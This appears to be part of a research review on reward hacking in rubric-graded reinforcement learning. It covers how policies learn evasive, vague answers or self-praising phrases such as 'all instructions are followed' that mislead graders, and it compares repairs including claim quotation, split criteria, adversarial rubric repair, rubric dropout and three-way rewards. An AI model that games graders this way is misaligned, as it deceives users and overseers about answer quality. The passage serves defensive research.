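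Across four of the runs, RHDA used an average of 1.7 million tokens and cost about 5 cents per run. Claude Code with Claude Opus cost about $1.56, and the fixed monitor cost about 0.3 cents.

An accurate onset did not always come with the right explanation. In the run that rewarded blessing phrases, RHDA was only 7 steps late but attributed the problem to padding with commentary about the answer. A developer who acted on that alert might stop training in time but then fix the wrong thing.

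The published comparison covers only the six runs in which hacking occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate for healthy runs. None of the planted features was evasive wording. An agent that searches for repeated patterns could spot a repeated word or a blessing but miss an evasive answer, which lacks a claim and can be phrased in many ways. Researchers could use CHERRL to test this by planting a bonus for answers from which a reader can't recover a definite claim.

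Wang and colleagues recommend that auditors search a run the way the successful agents did. The auditor identifies a suspicious feature, measures how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, finds where it begins to rise, and reads many answers from around that point. For evasion, the auditor could measure the share of newly passed answers that fail the recoverable-claim check.

Looking only at the beginning and end of training is not enough to tell when hacking started. In an early trial, an agent running on a different model took this approach with the run that rewarded specific words in VerInstruct. It recognised the hacking but placed the onset at the final checkpoint, step 631, more than 500 steps too late.

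## Changing the grader, the rubric and the reward

How to fix a false pass depends on its cause. If a vague answer passed a criterion it did not meet, the developer has to change the grader. If it met the criterion but gave the user no information, the developer has to rewrite the criterion. If vague answers score higher than an honest "I don't know", the developer has to change the reward.

### Making the grader find the claim

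A developer can require the grader to quote the words that state a claim before marking the criterion as met. For the criterion "States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding", the grader would find nothing suitable to quote in the earlier answer, "Warfarin slows clotting, so doctors like to know before a patient adds ibuprofen", because it never states the risk. A short program can check that the quoted words occur in the answer, but not that they state the claim. The developer should therefore instruct the grader to quote a passage that would answer the question by itself. Otherwise the grader could quote "vitamin K" from a list of three vitamins.

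Quotation should help most with inferred claims, which made up 17.9% of the wrong credits in the Scale AI study, though it wouldn't necessarily prevent all of them. The added cost is modest. The medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) averaged about 30 criteria. If each quotation took 30 tokens, the grader would write up to 900 more tokens per answer, which would cost about $540 for a million answers at the paper's listed price for GPT-4o-mini. The rule would also cause some undeserved fails when an answer spreads a claim over several sentences, and it can't apply to criteria about what an answer should leave out.

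Splitting compound criteria targets the most common error, in which the grader accepts one of two required elements. Suppose a single criterion worth 7 points requires an answer to advise against ibuprofen and explain the bleeding risk. A lenient grader might give all 7 points to an answer that only explains the risk. If the developer splits the criterion into 5 points for the advice and 2 for the explanation, the same answer earns 2. A strict grader would have given it nothing under the original criterion, so the developer may also want to withhold the 2 points unless the answer includes the advice. Splitting adds little to the grading cost when the grader checks the whole rubric in one call.

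He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, went further by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions with a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The average score on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but only to 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. They also report 55.7% for an even mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average only 52.8%. The benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

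With such a reward, an answer gets no credit for mentioning the topic or adding disclaimers unless it also makes the main claim. On a hard prompt, however, every answer in a group may score 0, or the only answer scoring above 0 may be one the grader passed by mistake.

For questions with short answers, a developer can run the recoverable-claim check before grading, so that a model extracts the final answer and the grader receives only that. This would also hide headings and other formatting from the grader. In the Scale AI medical runs, which produced roughly a million answers each, it would have added roughly a million model calls per run. The extractor also becomes part of the reward, so a policy could learn wording that leads the extractor to supply a missing claim. A simpler version needs no extractor. The policy puts its answer on a marked last line, and any response that leaves the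 line empty or lists several candidates fails. Neither version suits an open-ended medical answer with many claims.

A stronger grader should reduce many kinds of error at once, although in the Scale AI study it did not prevent the decline measured when graders judged answers without the rubric. Fine-tuning a grader on human verdicts is an alternative to using a larger one. He et al. had experts mark each criterion and justify their marks, then trained a second copy of Llama 4 Maverick on these judgements. The table shows its agreement with experts on held-out answers, measured by F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

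| Grader | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before tuning | 0.515 |
| After imitating expert judgements on about 5,000 prompts | 0.656 |
| After further reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

The tuned grader need not cost more to run than the original, but the expert labels are expensive. He et al. report that policies exploited the untuned grader more readily, but they support this with an example rather than rates. With an F1 of 0.728, the tuned grader still makes many errors that a policy could exploit.

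### Rewriting one leaky criterion

This invented case shows how to rewrite a criterion so that evasive answers no longer satisfy it, without punishing honest doubt. A patient on warfarin asks, "Does cranberry juice raise my risk of bleeding?" and the prompt supplies two documents. One is a trial in which a small glass a day made no difference to clotting. The other describes a few patients who bled after drinking large amounts. The documents therefore settle the question for a small glass but not for larger amounts.

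Four answers serve as tests:

- Evasive: "Cranberry juice and warfarin often come up together, so it makes sense to be careful about what you drink."
- Falsely certain: "No, cranberry juice is safe with warfarin, however much you drink."
- Stock phrase: "The evidence does not settle this."
- Justified: "A small glass a day made no difference in the trial. The evidence does not settle whether larger amounts raise the risk, because it comes only from individual cases."

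| Version of the criterion | Evasive | Falsely certain | Stock phrase | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discusses cranberry juice and warfarin with appropriate caution | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Gives a definite yes or no without hedging | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Gives a definite yes or no, or states that the evidence does not settle the question | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
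| 4. States that the evidence does not settle the question | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5. States the trial's finding for a small glass, and states that individual cases do not settle the risk of larger amounts | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Version 2 stops the evasive answer but rewards the most dangerous answer. Version 4 fixes that, but a policy could satisfy it by repeating one sentence. Version 5 works because it states both what the evidence supports and what remains open. The final rubric should list these as separate criteria.

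A developer can't reuse version 5 for other questions, because someone has to establish what the evidence supports for each prompt. For ibuprofen, for example, the evidence supports a definite answer, so "the evidence does not settle this" should fail. At ten minutes each, the 12,519 medical prompts in the Scale AI study would take about 2,100 hours.

Even careful rubric writers may guard against false certainty in only one direction. In one task from Qin and colleagues, the evidence was insufficient to say whether vitamin D reduces mortality, but their first list of forbidden claims still let an answer pass that said it does not. They tightened the list so that an unsupported "no" failed as well as an unsupported "yes". Their attacker exploited none of the rubrics they based directly on such lists. These rubrics gave an automatic zero to any answer with an unsupported claim, so points earned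 elsewhere could not make up for it.

### Adding criteria against known tricks

A simpler repair adds the same few criteria to every rubric. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues noticed that the policy had begun to praise its own answers with phrases such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. They added two criteria to every prompt's rubric, one requiring a clean response without artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requiring a complete last sentence. Their reward was all-or-nothing, so a response that failed either criterion received none.

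When the researchers removed these criteria, the policy tended to produce artifacts or overlong answers again. They say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison with an example. The overall gain of 6.7 points came from the whole training method, so it doesn't measure what the two criteria contributed.

Neither criterion would catch an evasive answer, because such an answer can be tidy and complete. A developer could add "States the claim the question asks for", but this generic criterion has the same weakness as version 2 above when the evidence doesn't support a claim. Fixed criteria work best for things that are faults in any answer, such as self-praise, whereas whether an answer is evasive depends on what the question and the evidence allow.

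### Attacking a rubric and repairing it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for weaknesses in each rubric before training. A language model first writes a rubric from the user's request. An automated loop then tries to break it:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. The grader checks that the answer really earns full marks.
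3. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, keeping each criterion to one requirement and including the facts needed to judge it.
5. The grader confirms that the flawed answer now loses marks, and a reviewer model checks the revision.

One example request is for the capital of France. The first rubric checks only the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the error. The revision loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

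The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases on average, against 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain did not come from longer rubrics.

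The rubrics also helped when the grader was weak. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 71.5% on one group of tests, though only from 74.0% to 74.7% on another. Many evasive answers get credit for what the grader fills in, and criteria that include the necessary facts leave it less to fill in.

Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small policies. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, and to 18.2% with the original ones. *Rubric Armor* calls this only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1-mini graded the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged most of the results, so the two may share weaknesses. A single model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, and it may miss the same fault in every role.

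The attacker could well submit evasive answers, since they fit its instructions, but the study does not report results for them separately. A revision to the rubric only has to take away some of the flawed answer's marks, so in a rubric with five equally weighted criteria, an evasive answer that fails only the new one still earns 80%. The repair model could also stop an evasive answer by forbidding hedges, which would penalize justified doubt too. A developer could guard against this by keeping an answer that expresses justified doubt in the loop and rejecting any revision that lowers its score.

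### Hiding criteria at random

The rubric in most training runs never changes, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns its reward at every step. Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, removes a random share $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each training step but always keeps at least three. Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if not. With $w_k$ and $g_k$ as the weight and the grader's mark, the reward is

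$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The same selection applies to all answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. The grader still marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

Dropout works by adding noise. Let $\delta_k$ be the answer's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over its group is $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently, the average lead shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, for every answer, and its variance is

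$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three. With $f = 0.5$, both answers lead by 1.5 points on average, but the variance is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from an answer whose lead depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this explanation only as an intuition.

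The table compares scores from two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without dropout. All scores are for the 8-billion-parameter policy and, except for the peak, are averaged over steps 400 to 600. The training grader's scores are derived from the published gap between the two graders.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Training grader's score | Stronger grader's score | Stronger grader's peak | Passes that the stronger grader rejected, as a share of all criteria |
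|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 68.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 67.9% | 29.2% | 30.9% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 68.5% | 30.1% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 87.6% | 50.4% | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 86.9% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 29.5% |

The training grader gave all three policies in each field almost the same score, so its scores could not have shown the improvement. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger grader's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who used the stronger grader to choose a checkpoint would get much of the benefit without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

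Most configurations had only one training run. The 4-billion-parameter medical configuration that dropped half the criteria had two, which scored 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout scored 23.2%. The gains in medicine are small enough to be chance, which is a less likely explanation for the gains in science at 8 billion parameters.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, because when one is dropped, the others still reward the same trick. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent in only 12.5% of steps. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three are absent in 50% of steps. Its reported advantage over ordinary dropout was 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point figure came from the repeated medical setting, where the comparison used the weaker of two ordinary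 dropout runs. The stronger ordinary run beat both Block Dropout runs.

Dropout can't help if the grader always passes vague answers on the criterion that demands a commitment, because those answers keep their average lead. Dropout could even weaken a criterion that does catch vague answers, because half the time the reward would omit the only criterion that separates a direct answer from an evasive one. Yang and colleagues mention a version that never drops certain criteria, but they did not test it. The criterion for the main claim would be an obvious one to keep.

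### Rewarding answers, abstention and errors differently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common training and evaluation methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They want developers to change how the dominant benchmarks are scored, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

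A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-k$ for a wrong answer. As with SimpleQA's penalized score, a policy that is right with probability $p$ does better on average to answer than to abstain when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

At $k = 1$ the threshold is 0.5.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used this reward with $k = 1$ and GRPO. Suppose a group has two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The mean reward is −0.375, and the abstention gets an advantage of +0.44. With a binary reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, it would get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, the binary reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero.

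The table shows average results on four factual benchmarks for two models. "With search" means the model received retrieved documents. The abstention rate is the share of responses left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with search | No training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with search | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
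| Llama 3.1 8B, with search | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without search | No training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without search | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without search | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-way reward greatly reduced wrong answers but also reduced right ones. Llama with search gave 28.9 points fewer wrong answers and 7.8 points fewer right answers than under the binary reward. Qwen without search ended with fewer right answers than before training. A leaderboard that counts only accuracy would rank models trained with the three-way reward lower, an incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

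The reward has no separate value for an evasive answer, so its effect on evasion depends on how the grader classifies vague wording. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of evasive answers as right. The next table shows the minimum probability of being right at which a committed answer is the policy's best choice.

| Penalty $k$ | No evasive answer passes | 60% pass, the rest count as abstentions | 60% pass, the rest count as wrong |
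|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the third column, evasion earns 0.6 on average, so it always earns more than open abstention. At $k = 1$, a vague answer earns more than a committed one even on a question the policy could answer correctly 75% of the time. Raising $k$ makes this worse because it increases the penalty for committed errors without changing the reward for evasion.

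Evasive answers must therefore score no higher on average than abstention, including the times when they slip through. If a share $e$ of them pass and the others lose $d$ points, this requires

$$e - (1-e)\,d \le 0, \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge \frac{e}{1-e}$$

With $e = 0.6$, the penalty has to be at least 1.5, which is more than the penalty for a wrong answer at $k = 1$. With $e = 0.1$, it only has to be about 0.11. A penalty slightly above the minimum would make open abstention the better choice.

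### The risk of teaching false certainty

The main objection to penalizing evasion is that it may train the policy to sound certain regardless of whether its answers are reliable. Existing results support this objection. Small graders in the EMBER tests already rejected many correct answers that expressed doubt, and the rubric that gave top marks to an invented probability for ivermectin also rewarded answers for not hedging.

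The grader should penalize an answer for failing to commit, not for using hedging words, and only where the evidence permits a commitment. "Probably vitamin K, but I'm not sure" names a vitamin, so it should pass. When the evidence is insufficient, an answer that explains why should earn full marks. When the evidence settles the question but the policy can't answer it, the policy can abstain openly for 0 points. These options let the policy avoid the penalty without bluffing.

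This reply is convincing in principle, but it relies on a grader that can tell honest doubt from evasion. Suppose the grader mistakes 20% of open abstentions for evasive answers and deducts 1.5 points each time. An abstention then earns −0.3 on average, and at $k = 1$ the policy does better to guess whenever it has more than a 35% chance of being right. With a penalty of 0.11, that threshold would be about 49%, close to the intended 50%. Reducing the number of evasive answers that pass, and only then adding a large penalty, is therefore safer.

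General instructions for writing rubrics only partly replace deciding what the evidence permits. When Qin and colleagues told three models to write rubrics that rewarded faithful use of evidence, failures fell from 31 to 20 on tasks with insufficient evidence, but only from 27 to 23 on tasks with conflicting sources. They did not test whether these rubrics gave refusals too much credit. In their small trial of ordinary sampling, five attempts yielded no honest answer on 5 of 18 tasks, so some policies may need examples of well-explained doubt before any rubric can reinforce it.

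Another option is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, has the model give an answer and a numerical confidence, and combines a score for correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. A model that reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over many questions, the model minimizes this score by reporting its true success rate, so it can commit to an answer without overstating its certainty. But the confidence can only be as accurate as the grader's verdicts. If a grader passed vague answers 90% of the time, this reward would train the policy to give vague answers and report 90% confidence in them.

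### Testing a repair on evasive wording

The training experiments in *AdvancedIF*, *Rubric Armor* and *Rubric Dropout* did not isolate evasive wording, and *TruthRL*'s main results do not separate vague answers from open abstentions. The argument here for quotation, splitting and extraction is based on the kinds of error that graders make, not on a trial with evasive answers. In the closest direct test, rubrics ranked correct answers above polished refusals, but those refusals openly declined to answer.

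A developer can test a repair by training two policies that differ only in that repair, with several runs of each. Readers who don't know which policy wrote an answer then apply the recoverable-claim check to answers that passed the grader. The test should include questions that the evidence can't settle, because otherwise a repair that makes the policy bluff instead of evade would look like a success. For the three-way reward, the readers should also check how many of the answers that the grader counted as abstentions openly say that the model doesn't know.
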